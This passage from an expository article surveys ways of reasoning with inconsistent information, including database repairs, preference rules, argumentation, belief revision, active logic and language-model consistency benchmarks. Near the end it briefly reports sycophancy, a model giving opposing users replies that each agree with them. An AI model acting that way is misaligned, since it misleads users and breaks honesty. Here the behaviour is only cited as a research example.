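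Jef Wijsen and Paraschos Koutris proved that when the only rules are that each table has a unique key, queries that use no table twice fall into three groups. Some have a rewriting, some have none but still take only polynomial time, and the rest are coNP-complete. The structure of the query determines which group it belongs to. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) describes this result.

That classification describes how the work grows with the data when the query is fixed. A rewritten query can alternate between "there is" and "for every" once for each table it uses, so long queries can take a lot of computation. Hannula proved that if the query is part of the input, answering even queries that all have rewritings is a level harder than coNP. The work stays polynomial if each key is a single column and a fixed number of the query's variables determine all the others.

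Rewriting works well on large databases. Fan and colleagues tested it on 551 million rows of data, about 400 gigabytes, from the programming site Stack Overflow, and their system beat the other rewriting systems on all five queries. In the table of votes, 31% of the rows violated the key the researchers had chosen. Yet four of the queries lost no answers when answers had to hold in every repair, and the fifth lost only 5 of 1,250. In an artificial database the researchers built with 10% of its rows in conflict, one query lost 45% of its possible answers. The share of answers lost to sceptical reasoning depends less on the number of conflicts than on whether the query involves them.

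### Preferring some repairs to others

People often have reason to trust one of two conflicting facts more. In *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases*, Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2009) let users say which fact they would rather keep, and then consider only the best repairs. If the robot's owner trusts the camera over the dishwasher, only {a, s} is left, and the robot can conclude that the cup is on the table.

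"Best" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four statements, w, x, y and z, form a ring, and each conflicts with its two neighbours. The repairs are {w, y} and {x, z}. Suppose someone prefers w to x, and y to z.

- A repair is *globally optimal* if no change would replace every lost statement with one that is preferred to it. Changing from {x, z} to {w, y} does this, so only {w, y} is globally optimal.
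- A repair is *Pareto-optimal* if no change would gain a single statement that is preferred to all the lost ones. Neither w nor y is preferred to both x and z, so both repairs are Pareto-optimal.

The globally optimal definition seems to fit the stated preferences better, but it is harder to compute with. The table shows the worst case for the simplest widely used language for *ontologies*. An ontology is a set of general rules about kinds of things, such as "every associate professor is a member of the faculty".

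| Repairs considered | Every repair | Common part | Some repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | hard | easy | easy |
| Pareto-optimal | hard | hard | hard |
| Globally optimal | harder | harder | harder |

"Easy" means polynomial time. "Hard" means coNP-complete, or NP-complete for the last column. "Harder" means a level above that, because the program needs a search within a search, as it does for Priest's extended logic. In richer languages, some of the easy cases become hard. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) gives one such language, in which even the some-repair test without priorities is NP-complete.

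### Where priorities come from

Thousands of pairs of conflicting facts are too many to rank by hand. In *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025) therefore let the designer write general rules instead. Their example is a university database that lists the same person as an associate professor, a full professor and a clerk. One rule ranks recently added facts above older ones. Another ranks "full professor" above "associate professor", because promotions go in that direction. A third ranks administrative jobs above academic ones if the database has no record of the person teaching. Other rules can rank facts by the reliability of their sources.

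Rules for preferring one fact to another can disagree. If one fact is newer and the other has a more reliable source, each is preferred to the other, and the preferences form a cycle. No general procedure can determine in advance whether a set of rules will produce a cycle. To remove cycles, the designer can rank the rules by importance and drop each preference that a chain of equally or more important preferences contradicts. In tests, this was usually the fastest method and kept nearly as many preferences as a more elaborate one. A cruder method, which keeps only the rules ranked above the first cycle, often left no preferences. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that several of these methods match known ways of repairing an inconsistent set of facts, so the designer is again resolving inconsistency, this time among preferences.

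On two of the harder datasets, with about 75,000 and about two million facts, the 2025 system took from 16 to over 1,200 times as long as an older program described in *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (2022). Running time depended heavily on how many facts each conflict involved. With two million facts and three million conflicts, finding the smallest conflicting sets took no more than 42 seconds when each conflict involved at most two facts, but over 45 hours when 40 of the conflicts involved ten. The researchers generated the dates and reliability scores at random, so the tests measure speed but can't show whether such rules tend to favour the true fact.

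Some systems sort facts into levels of priority instead of comparing them in pairs. *Incremental, inconsistency-resilient reasoning over Description Logic Abox streams* (2026) applies this method to continuous streams of data. Its repairs remove several low-priority facts rather than one high-priority fact, so many weak reports can't override a strong one. This is sensible when a single bad source repeats itself, but not when the weak reports are independent.

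### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very general way to settle conflicts. *Abstract argumentation* ignores what arguments say and considers only which of them attack which others. Suppose the robot has three arguments:

- **Camera:** the camera shows the cup on the table, so it is on the table.
- **Log:** the dishwasher's log lists the cup, so it is in the dishwasher.
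- **Date:** the log is from yesterday, so it is no guide to where the cup is now.

Camera and Log attack each other, and Date attacks Log. The *grounded set* contains the arguments that a very cautious reasoner would accept:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. This gives Date.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. This removes Log.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected. This adds Camera.
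4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The grounded set is Date and Camera, so the robot concludes that the cup is on the table. Without Date, the other two arguments attack each other and the grounded set is empty. The robot then can't even conclude that the cup is in the kitchen, although both arguments imply it. Dung also defined less cautious ways of choosing a set, which in this case give either Camera alone or Log alone. He showed that default logic is a special case of his framework. The designer still has to specify what counts as an argument and what counts as an attack.

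A database can supply the arguments and attacks automatically. Each stored fact becomes an argument, and it attacks any fact it conflicts with unless that other fact has priority over it. When three or more facts conflict only when taken together, like the three statements about the Chernobyl reactor, the others jointly attack each one. *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks* (2026) is about these collective attacks. The resulting grounded set is always consistent and contains only facts that are in every optimal repair. A program can compute it in polynomial time if the conflicts have a limited size.

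Bienvenu and colleagues were the first to implement this idea, in 2026, and it worked better than they had expected. In one dataset of about 75,000 facts, 44% were involved in conflicts. Of 1,641 possible answers to eight queries, the grounded set established 1,500. Given ten minutes for each of the other 141, the solver determined whether each one held in every Pareto-optimal repair, and found that 26 did. With globally optimal repairs, it ran out of time on 82 of the 141. The grounded set took between one and about two minutes to compute, not counting the time to find which facts attacked which. On datasets of about two million facts, the program succeeded when few facts were in conflict but ran out of its eight gigabytes of memory when more were.

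These results depend on having many priorities, and the rules for the test data settled between 60% and 90% of the conflicts. When there are no priorities and conflicts occur only between pairs of facts, the grounded set is the set of facts common to all the repairs.

### Changing one's mind

A robot that relies on repairs never decides where the cup is unless priorities settle the matter. *Belief revision* theory describes a reasoner that takes in new information and always ends up with one consistent set of beliefs. Its standard form, called AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, the same Makinson who described the preface paradox. They listed conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. When a reasoner revises its beliefs to take in a statement p:

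- The new beliefs include everything that follows from them.
- The new beliefs include p.
- They include nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs together with p.
- If p is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner gives up none of them.
- The new beliefs are consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- Statements that are logically equivalent to p lead to the same result.

Two more conditions relate revising by "p and q" to revising by p alone.

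Suppose the robot believes that the cup is on the table and the stove is on, and then learns that the cup is in the dishwasher. It has to accept the new report, so to stay consistent it must give up either the old report or the rule that a cup can't be in both places. The conditions allow either choice. If the robot ranks the rule above the old report, it ends up with the repair {b, s} and still believes that the pan is hot.

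Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also showed how to carry out a revision. The reasoner finds the largest parts of its old beliefs that don't imply "not p", selects the best of them, keeps what these have in common, and adds p. This closely resembles taking the common part of the preferred repairs. But if the reasoner selects *all* the largest parts, and p contradicts its old beliefs, it is left with only p and the consequences of p. This happens because the old beliefs include all their own consequences. A robot that believes "not p" and "the stove is on" also believes "not p, or the stove is off". One of the largest parts keeps that last statement and drops "the stove is on", because the two together imply "not p". The common part therefore lacks "the stove is on", although the stove had nothing to do with p. Repairs avoid this problem because they are made from stored facts, not from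 everything that follows from them.

The reasoner must therefore rank its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, which the theory calls their *entrenchment*. The theory describes what form the ranking must have but doesn't provide the ranking itself. In Elio's experiments, people's rankings depended on what they knew about the subject.

Committing to one set of beliefs also discards information. If the robot later learns that the dishwasher report was a mistake, the AGM conditions don't require it to believe the table report again. A database that keeps both reports and works with repairs can delete the mistaken one.

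### Must the newest information win?

Perlis objected to the second condition, that the reasoner always accepts the new statement. He called this "recency-prejudice" and thought it conflicted with common sense. In one of his examples, a man thinks he sees his wife drive past in her car, which he believes is being repaired. He stares, notices that the number plate is different, and keeps his old belief. In another, someone reads a news story about the orbit of Mars, "the first planet", and its importance for testing general relativity, and concludes without looking for further evidence that the reporter meant Mercury.

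The robot accepts whichever report arrives second, so the order of arrival determines whether it concludes that the cup is in the dishwasher or on the table. Preferring the later report makes sense when the cup may have moved, but the order shouldn't matter when both reports describe the same moment.

A defender of AGM can reply that the theory covers only what happens after a reasoner has decided to accept something, and that judging the evidence is a separate task. Later theorists, including Sven Ove Hansson, also studied revision in which the reasoner may reject the new statement. That answers the objection to the condition itself, but Perlis's main concern was the period before the decision, when the man has seen the car and has not yet read the number plate. He has to compare the two beliefs while trusting neither, and he may receive more information as he does so. AGM describes the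 beliefs before and after a revision, but nothing in between. The preference rules for databases are more flexible here, since a more important rule can overrule "prefer the newer fact".

### Keeping a record of reasons

Perlis named one early exception to the general insistence on consistency, a program that Jon Doyle described in 1979. Doyle's *truth maintenance system* stores the reasons for each belief along with the belief. A reason can include the absence of another belief, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, makes defaults possible. With the extra rule about clearing the table, the robot's record might look like this:

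| Belief | Reason |
|---|---|
| The cup is in the kitchen | The cup is on the table |
| The cup is in the kitchen | The cup is in the dishwasher |
| The table needs clearing | The cup is on the table |
| The pan is hot | The stove is on, and the robot doesn't believe it is broken |

When the robot derives a contradiction, the system traces it back to the assumptions that produced it and withdraws one. If it withdraws the report that the cup is on the table, it also withdraws "The table needs clearing", which was based only on that report. It keeps "The cup is in the kitchen", because the other reason for that conclusion still holds. If the robot later finds out that the table report was right, the system can use the record to identify which conclusions to restore.

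A reasoner needs this kind of record to correct its mistakes, and the approach greatly influenced practical AI systems. But the record doesn't determine which assumption the robot should withdraw, and the robot can't use it to find a contradiction it hasn't yet derived. Doyle's system also works with one consistent set of assumptions at a time, so it has to switch back and forth to compare alternatives.

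In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that avoids the switching. It labels each conclusion with every smallest set of assumptions that supports it, and keeps a list of the sets that conflict. "The cup is in the kitchen" has the labels {a} and {b}, and {a, b} is on the list of conflicts. Every repair contains a or b, so the cup is in the kitchen in every repair. Bienvenu and colleagues' programs also start from the smallest sets of facts that support an answer and the smallest sets that conflict. Having all the alternatives available at once can require exponentially many of these sets.

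### Separating contexts in advance

The methods described so far deal with conflicts once they are in the data. The builders of Cyc tried to keep many conflicting statements apart from the start by assigning each statement to at least one context, called a *microtheory*. A microtheory can inherit statements from more general ones. Someone who asks a question specifies a microtheory, and Cyc uses only the statements in that microtheory and those it inherits.

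One microtheory can include the statement that vampires don't exist, and another, about a novel, that Dracula is a vampire. A table can be solid in the microtheory of everyday objects and mostly empty space in the microtheory of atoms. A program shouldn't resolve these conflicts by deleting one of the statements, because each is right in its own context. Microtheories also speed up reasoning, since the program has fewer statements to search.

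The household robot could have one microtheory for the camera and another for the dishwasher, both inheriting the general rules about cups and kitchens. Each would be consistent, and each would imply that the cup is in the kitchen. But this works only because the designer expected those two sources to disagree. If the camera sends conflicting reports, they end up in the same microtheory. Even where the division is right, the robot can't conclude from either microtheory alone that the cup is in the kitchen according to both sources. A program has to query each microtheory and compare the answers, much as it would with repairs.

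Boundaries can also separate facts that need to be used together, as they did for Cherniak's Smith and his match. A designer can prevent this by making one microtheory inherit from the other, but only after realising that someone will need both. When two statements within one microtheory conflict, Cyc still has to weigh the arguments.

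## How can a system act before a contradiction is resolved?

Repairs and belief revision determine which conclusions a robot may draw from conflicting reports, but not what it should do when someone wants the cup now and nobody knows which report is right. *Making inconsistency respectable*, by the logicians Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter (1991), began a line of work that treats an inconsistency as a reason to act, and not always as a fault to remove. Perlis similarly claimed that in everyday thinking, a detected contradiction is often the reasoner's best guide to what to do next.

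### Contradictions as signals

One of Perlis's examples is a person who reaches for a coffee cup while reading and finds nothing there. The belief that the cup is within reach conflicts with what the person's fingers feel. Someone may have moved the cup, the reader may misremember where it was, or the hand may be in the wrong place. The reader looks up without trying to work out which of these is true.

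A contradiction shows that something is wrong and roughly where to look, but not what the mistake is. Different contradictions may also call for different responses. Hunter and Konieczny's *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information* describes a taxpayer who claims six children on one form and none on another. If the tax office corrected the record at once, it would destroy evidence of possible fraud, so it should keep both forms and investigate.

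Software developers have a version of this problem, because the people who commission a program often want incompatible things from it. Finkelstein, Gabbay and colleagues (1994), in *Inconsistency Handling in Multiperspective Specifications*, proposed detecting such conflicts by classical logic and letting the context determine the response. Hunter and Nuseibeh (1995), in *Managing Inconsistent Specifications*, give an example of a rule for this. If two sets of data conflict, the likely cause is a spelling mistake, and the system did not suspect one at either of the last two moments, it asks the user to check the spelling. They distinguish four kinds of response, which the household robot could also use:

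- **Ignore the conflict.** The robot carries on cooking, since the cup has nothing to do with the stove.
- **Work around it.** The robot brings a different cup.
- **Remove it.** The robot looks on the table and corrects its data.
- **Improve the situation without removing it.** The robot notes that the dishwasher's log is a day old, which will help whoever settles the question later.

Hunter and Nuseibeh admit that choosing the right response is still difficult. The robot also needs a way to notice the conflict and stop relying on the disputed statements while it chooses a response.

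### Reasoning one step at a time

Default logic and the four-valued logics specify everything that follows from a set of statements, however long it would take to derive. *Active logic*, which Perlis and his colleagues developed at the University of Maryland, specifies what a reasoner believes at each moment. Reasoning proceeds in numbered steps, and the conclusions drawn at one step become available at the next. The basic rule is the clock rule:

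- At step t, the reasoner believes "it is now t".
- At step t + 1, it believes "it is now t + 1" and no longer believes "it is now t".

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the rule with a lunch appointment. At 11:30 a person believes that if it is 11:45, it is time to walk to the restaurant. Nothing follows from this until the clock rule produces the belief that it is 11:45. One step later, which in the example is one second, the person concludes that it is time to walk. Other logics can express that lunch is at noon, but their "now" stays the same while they prove theorems, so a program that uses them can't detect that its own reasoning is making it late.

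The same steps give a reasoner time to respond to a contradiction. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, give two further rules:

- **Inheritance.** A belief carries over to the next step unless its negation is also among the current beliefs. Beliefs about the current time never carry over.
- **Conflict recognition.** If the reasoner believes both P and "not P" at step t, then at step t + 1 it records that they conflicted at step t.

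The reasoner records that it believed both P and "not P", and stops using either as a premise. This record is consistent, because a reasoner can have believed both statements even though they can't both be true. The reasoner can then use the record to look for the cause of the conflict, or avoid both statements for a while.

### Does the robot derive the same conclusion again?

The robot starts with its three facts: the cup is on the table (a), the cup is in the dishwasher (b) and the stove is on (s). It also has its four rules: if a then not b; if a then the cup is in the kitchen (k); if b then k; and if s then the pan is hot (h). Suppose that at each step it applies every rule whose condition it believes.

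| Step | Beliefs, apart from the rules and the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, s |
| 1 | a, b, s, not b, k, h |
| 2 | a, s, not b, k, h, and a record that b and "not b" conflicted at step 1 |

At step 2, the inheritance rule drops both b and "not b". But the robot still believes a and "if a then not b", so it immediately derives "not b" again. It can't derive b, the dishwasher report, again because b was a stored fact with no premises. The robot therefore ends up believing the table report, with no evidence that this report is better. As with Jaśkowski's "if", the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule had been "if b then not a", the robot would have kept the dishwasher report.

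The designer could let the robot also use rules backwards. At step 1 it would then infer "not a" from b, so both reports would be directly contradicted, and at step 2 it would drop them both. It would still believe that the cup is in the kitchen and the pan is hot, as a sensible person would. However, this works only if a single rule connects the reports. If a instead implies some statement c, and c implies "not b", the robot derives c from a and "not c" from b, drops c and "not c", and derives them again at every later step.

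A more reliable remedy would be for the robot to use the record to reject any statement that appears in an unresolved conflict, even one it has just derived. That keeps "not b" out but leaves a in place, so to treat the two reports alike the robot must also trace "not b" back to a. To do this, it must store the reason for each belief, as Doyle's truth maintenance system does. In that system, a separate process uses the reasons to resolve contradictions, whereas in active logic the reasoner resolves them as part of its ordinary reasoning.

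The robot also needs the reasons for its conclusions so that it can withdraw them. Without those reasons, it keeps the conclusion "the table needs clearing" even after dropping the report it was based on, that the cup is there.

### One name for two things

Sometimes conflicting statements are both true, and they seem to conflict only because the same name is used for two individuals. Perlis describes a robot, Roberta, who believes that John is tall and hears from Stan that John is short. They argue until they realise that they are talking about different people. In a similar example from Anderson and colleagues, a reasoner believes that John is reading and that John is wagging his tail. It can replace "John" with two names, John1 for the person and John2 for the dog.

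The household robot could likewise suppose that there are two cups, one on the table and one in the dishwasher. But splitting one thing into two can always remove a contradiction. Anderson and colleagues prove that any finite set of statements about the world becomes consistent if each occurrence of each basic statement gets its own label. For example, "p" and "not p" become "p1" and "not p2", which are compatible. So removing a contradiction by relabelling is no evidence that there are really two things. The reasoner needs other evidence, such as the knowledge that people read and dogs wag their tails.

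Relabelling also has a part in the formal definition of what follows in active logic. The idea is that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may not yet have realised that two occurrences of a statement are the same. In Anderson and colleagues' version, a statement about the world follows in one step if a reasoner can reach it like this:

1. Relabel the occurrences of basic statements so that the whole set of beliefs becomes consistent.
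2. Remove any pair of beliefs that would be a direct contradiction without the labels.
3. Draw a conclusion from the remaining beliefs by classical logic.

Under this definition, an inconsistent set of beliefs doesn't prove everything, so explosion fails. The beliefs that remain after step 2 are consistent, and a consistent set never classically implies a self-contradictory statement such as "the stove is on and the stove is not on".

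This gives the robot less protection than it seems to, because the definition of a longer proof lets each stage start from only some of the conclusions of the stage before, with new labels. The robot can still prove that the pan is not hot:

1. Give b one label where it is a stored fact and another where it occurs in the rule "if a then not b". The beliefs are now consistent, and from them follow both "not b" and "b or not h".
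2. Start again from these two conclusions alone, and give b the same label in both. They are consistent, and "not h" follows.

The same two stages lead to any other statement that doesn't contradict itself. A working program's choice of inference rules keeps it from making such proofs. The robot in the table above can't make the proof because it only applies "if … then" rules, and the proof needs the rule for adding a disjunct.

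Hunter and Nuseibeh built that restriction into their *quasi-classical logic*, which lets a reasoner use disjunctive syllogism freely but add a disjunct only as the last step of a proof. The robot can then prove that the pan is hot and the cup is in the kitchen. It can't prove that the pan is not hot, because it would have to add "or the pan is not hot" in the middle of the proof. Each conclusion also carries labels for the assumptions behind it, so the robot can check which of those assumptions are in dispute.

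Hunter and Nuseibeh tried their approach on the requirements for a wine warehouse's ordering system. Acme, a company that has a poor credit rating and doesn't pay promptly, orders ten cases of Bordeaux that is near the end of its shelf life. The chief wine taster's rule is to send out such wine, and the logistics manager's rule is to refuse customers with poor credit. The managing director's rule is to check the credit of any customer who is neither a government body nor a prompt payer. The first two rules conflict over the wine, but no rule conflicts with the credit check, so the developers can start designing that part of the program. The check isn't entirely independent of the dispute, since a mistake in the record of the order would remove both the conflict and the reason for the check. Hunter and Nuseibeh assume that the facts about the order are right and that the two rules probably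 caused the conflict, and they suggest consulting the people who made the rules.

### Note, assess, guide

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, extended the approach from contradictions to anything that goes wrong. They wanted to overcome *brittleness*, AI systems' tendency to fail when something slightly unexpected happens. In their *metacognitive loop*, the system notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place. It monitors its own decision-making and changes it if necessary. They describe working systems that use the loop, and *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* includes an application to an autonomous vehicle.

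An anomaly here is a mismatch between what the system expects and what it observes. If the system stores both as statements, the mismatch is a contradiction that the rules of active logic can detect. Perlis's example of a lock shows how the three stages might work. Roberta has a combination written on a piece of paper and believes it opens the lock.

- **Note.** She dials the combination and the lock doesn't open.
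- **Assess.** She tries several more times, in case she made a slip. She then considers whether the lock is broken or the paper is wrong, and decides that the lock works.
- **Guide.** She suspects that rain has smudged the ink or that someone copied a digit wrongly, so she tries combinations similar to the one on the paper.

If a woman has a six-digit combination written on paper and one digit is wrong, she has at most 54 variations to try instead of nearly a million. She has so few to try because she doubts the written combination but still uses it. A system that deleted its false belief about the combination would have no digits to vary.

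Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue in *The Metacognitive Loop* that designers can't prepare a solution for every possible failure, but that a system needs only a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies. People's strategies include ignoring the problem, getting help, and trial and error. The claim is plausible in terms of coverage, since these three are available in almost any situation. But a short list of strategies makes the assessment stage harder, because the system has to determine when a general strategy is safe, as trial and error is for opening a lock but not for finding out whether a pan is hot.

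### Guessing or checking

A robot can often act well without determining which report is right. It should take any action that is right under every repair, such as going to the kitchen.

Perlis tells a longer story in which Roberta and Stan plan to paint a barn. Roberta sees a sign saying that the shops on Main Street are closed, and concludes that Stan can't get a ladder in time. When she reaches the barn, a note from Stan says that the ladder is already there and that he will be back at 12:30. She works out from a tag on the ladder that he went to another branch of the shop, but not how he knew about it. She considers going to that branch for a second ladder, but it is 12:25, so she waits. She can make this decision without knowing how Stan found out about the other branch.

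When the best action differs between repairs, the robot must guess or check. Suppose that, once the robot is in the kitchen, fetching the cup takes 1 minute if it looks in the right place first and 3 minutes if it doesn't. Asking the owner, who always knows where the cup is, adds half a minute. Exactly one report is right, and the report the robot trusts more is right with probability p.

- **Guessing** takes p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p minutes on average.
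- **Asking** takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 minutes.

Guessing is faster on average if 3 − 2p is less than 1.5, that is, if p is more than 75%. At 90% a guess takes 1.2 minutes on average, and at 50% it takes 2. In general, the robot should guess when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the extra time a wrong guess takes, is less than the time that checking adds.

How probable a claim must be before a system acts on it depends heavily on the stakes, as Kyburg's account of full belief would suggest. Suppose two sensors disagree about whether the stove is on. Touching a hot pan would put the robot's gripper out of action for 60 minutes, and measuring the pan's temperature takes half a minute. The robot should touch the pan without measuring only if the chance that it is hot is below 1 in 120. A report that is 95% likely to be right is good enough for finding a cup, but its 1 in 20 chance of error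 is too high for touching the pan.

Asking the owner is less useful if the owner can be wrong. If the owner is right 90% of the time and the robot does whatever the owner says, asking takes 0.5 + 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.7 minutes on average. Guessing is then faster on average if the more trusted report is over 65% likely to be right.

These calculations need probabilities, and a contradiction doesn't supply any. The robot can estimate them by recording which source was right each time it fetched something. Guessing adds to this record, because a robot that looks on the table finds out whether the cup is there. The tax office gets no such feedback, since accepting one of the two forms wouldn't reveal how many children the taxpayer has.

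### The cost of withholding judgement

Dropping both statements protects the robot only from drawing false conclusions from them. Anderson and colleagues say that no general method exists for deciding between P and "not P", and that a reasoner may have to accept uncertainty. The robot should at least keep the weaker belief that the cup is in one of the two places. It can recover this belief if its records show which reports it dropped.

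Delay can also be harmful. Suppose the owner wants the cup by noon and isn't answering the robot's question. Fetching the cup takes 3 minutes if the robot's first guess is wrong, so it can wait until 11:57 and still be certain of finishing on time. If it waits until 11:59, it will succeed only if its first guess is right. A robot with the clock rule can detect when it must stop waiting. In other cases, a system shouldn't wait at all. If a smoke detector reports a fire and a camera shows none, calling the owner immediately does little harm even if the alarm is false, but investigating for a minute could let a real fire spread.

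### Contradictions that nobody notices

An active logic system can respond to a contradiction only after detecting it, and it detects only direct contradictions. The robot can derive a direct contradiction from its two reports in a single inference. If a chain of fifty rules connected the reports, the robot might act many times before the contradiction appeared. Anderson and colleagues accept this because people also hold contradictory beliefs without knowing it.

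For languages with "all" and "some", a program that tries every possible proof will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may never end. A robot that has searched for an hour without finding a contradiction therefore can't tell whether its beliefs are consistent or it needs to search longer. Hunter and Nuseibeh avoid this problem by restricting the language so that rules can refer only to a fixed set of named objects. A program can then always finish checking for consistency, although it may take a very long time.

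Perlis expected household robots to leave the factory with contradictions deep in their knowledge bases. He thought this might do little harm, because everyday reasoning uses short chains of inference that seldom reach them. He advised against extensive theorem-proving in such a system, because it might uncover more contradictions than the system could resolve. A reasoner needs some undisputed beliefs to settle a dispute, and it would have none left if it found contradictions on every subject.

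This is reasonable advice for most purposes, and observation will expose some of the hidden errors anyway. A robot that finds no cup on the table has found a direct contradiction, even if it never noticed that the dishwasher's log conflicted with its belief. But it learns this only after acting on the false belief. That is acceptable when the mistake is about a cup, but not when it is like that of Cherniak's Smith, who lit a match to look into a petrol tank. Before an action that it can't undo, a robot should therefore search harder than usual for reasons against it, though it doesn't have to check its whole knowledge base. Before touching the pan, for instance, it can try to prove that the pan is hot.

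## Do language models contradict themselves about everyday facts?

A robot can prove that the pan is hot only if someone has given it the rule that a lit stove heats a pan. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up such knowledge without a knowledge base. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast collection of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more probable. The fact that stoves heat pans helps to predict what happens in a story when someone touches a pan on a lit stove. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on scores for its own answers. The finished model has no separate entry about stoves that anyone could look up, delete or compare with another entry.

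People therefore have to infer a model's "beliefs" from its answers. One answer is weak evidence, because models usually choose words partly at random and may reply differently to another wording. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single belief behind many answers. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three subjects, one of which was whether a patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one number per case, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. The capable models' decisions largely fit their stated probabilities, which makes these beliefs resemble Perlis's use-beliefs.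 However, some of a model's answers may still conflict even when one number predicts most of them.

### Tests of common sense

Most tests of common sense are multiple-choice. In a WinoGrande example from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the model must choose what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Physical IQA tests knowledge of how to use objects, and Social IQA tests understanding of people's motives and reactions.

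SimpleBench has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, designed to be easier for ordinary people than for models. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, according to an early version of the SimpleBench leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4% and Claude Fable 81.9%. In September 2026 the website Tabbit listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, above the human average of 83.7%. That average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its margin of error is about five percentage points, and the model's lead may not be real. Even so, the gap between people and the best models on this test has closed. Other collections of puzzles stayed hard for models a little longer. In *BrainBench*, published in March 2026, the best of eight models solved 80.3% of 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy.

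High scores can overstate a model's understanding. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit of HellaSwag in which models often chose the same answer even when the auditors replaced the scene with irrelevant text. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models with downloadable weights on the four older tests and eight other tasks. Scores on the four tests predicted performance well on only a few of the other tasks, chiefly reasoning about characters' false beliefs and about the physical consequences of actions.

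Even a well-made test of this kind usually includes each question only once, in one wording. A model can answer every question correctly and still give a different answer when someone rephrases one of them.

### What models have to be consistent about

Training has the same blind spot. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual methods score each answer separately, so nothing in them directly penalises two answers that conflict. They propose scoring groups of answers together. Researchers test for consistency of several kinds:

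- **Under repetition.** Someone asks the same question again, and the answers should be compatible.
- **Under rewording.** "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" should get the same answer. So should a question with an irrelevant addition, such as the user's own opinion.
- **Under negation.** "Are cats mammals?" and "Is it false that cats are mammals?" should get opposite answers.
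- **Across linked answers.** If a model says that one event came before a second and the second before a third, it should also say that the first came before the third.

A model can pass all these consistency tests and still get the facts wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

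### Why one contradiction doesn't spread

Explosion affects a reasoner that accepts everything its premises prove, but a language model doesn't compute the consequences of its earlier answers. It produces a probable continuation of the text it is given, and few texts argue from a contradiction about whales to the conclusion that Paris is in Germany. Unlike the household robot's selective prover, a language model has no fixed rules of inference that would lead to an unwanted proof if it ran for longer. But if a programmer copies the model's contradictory answers into a classical theorem prover, the prover can derive any statement from them.

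In ordinary use the harm is more local and harder to see. At least one of two contradictory answers is false, but a user normally sees only one of them. Pres and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Two people with opposite opinions may ask the same question and each receive a reply that supports them, and each conversation looks fine on its own. Programs that combine many answers have a different problem. If a program uses a model to compare historical events in pairs, the answers may not fit any timeline.

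### The 2025 study of simple relations

Lin and colleagues tested twelve models for this problem. In one task, they asked whether each of 20 well-known artworks, such as films and novels, came out before or after each of the others. Asking about every pair in both directions gave 380 questions. Other tasks compared the birth dates of historical figures or the positions of American cities and states.

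The researchers scored the answers by drawing an arrow for each one, from the earlier item to the later one. The answers are consistent if the items can be put in a line with every arrow pointing forwards, which is impossible if any arrows form a loop. Finding the smallest number of arrows to remove to break every loop is too slow in general, so the researchers used a quick method to choose an order and counted the arrows that pointed backwards. They divided this count by half the number of questions, so GPT-4o's score of 4.2% for artworks means that 8 of its 380 answers conflicted with the chosen order.

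In a separate test, they described a fictional map with contradictory directions and asked the model where one place was relative to another. The instructions allowed the model to reply that the information was inconsistent. The last column of the table shows how often it gave that reply in 380 trials.

| Model | Inconsistency: artworks | Inconsistency: older historical figures | Inconsistency: recent figures | Noticed the contradictory directions |
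|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 9% |

GPT-4o contradicted itself about artworks less than o4-mini did, but it nearly always missed a contradiction in its prompt. A model stays consistent across separate conversations by recalling the same dates every time, whereas noticing a contradiction in a prompt requires it to work through the statements and compare them. o1-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, were good at noticing contradictions. Every map in this test was contradictory, so the percentages don't measure how often the models would have called a consistent map inconsistent.

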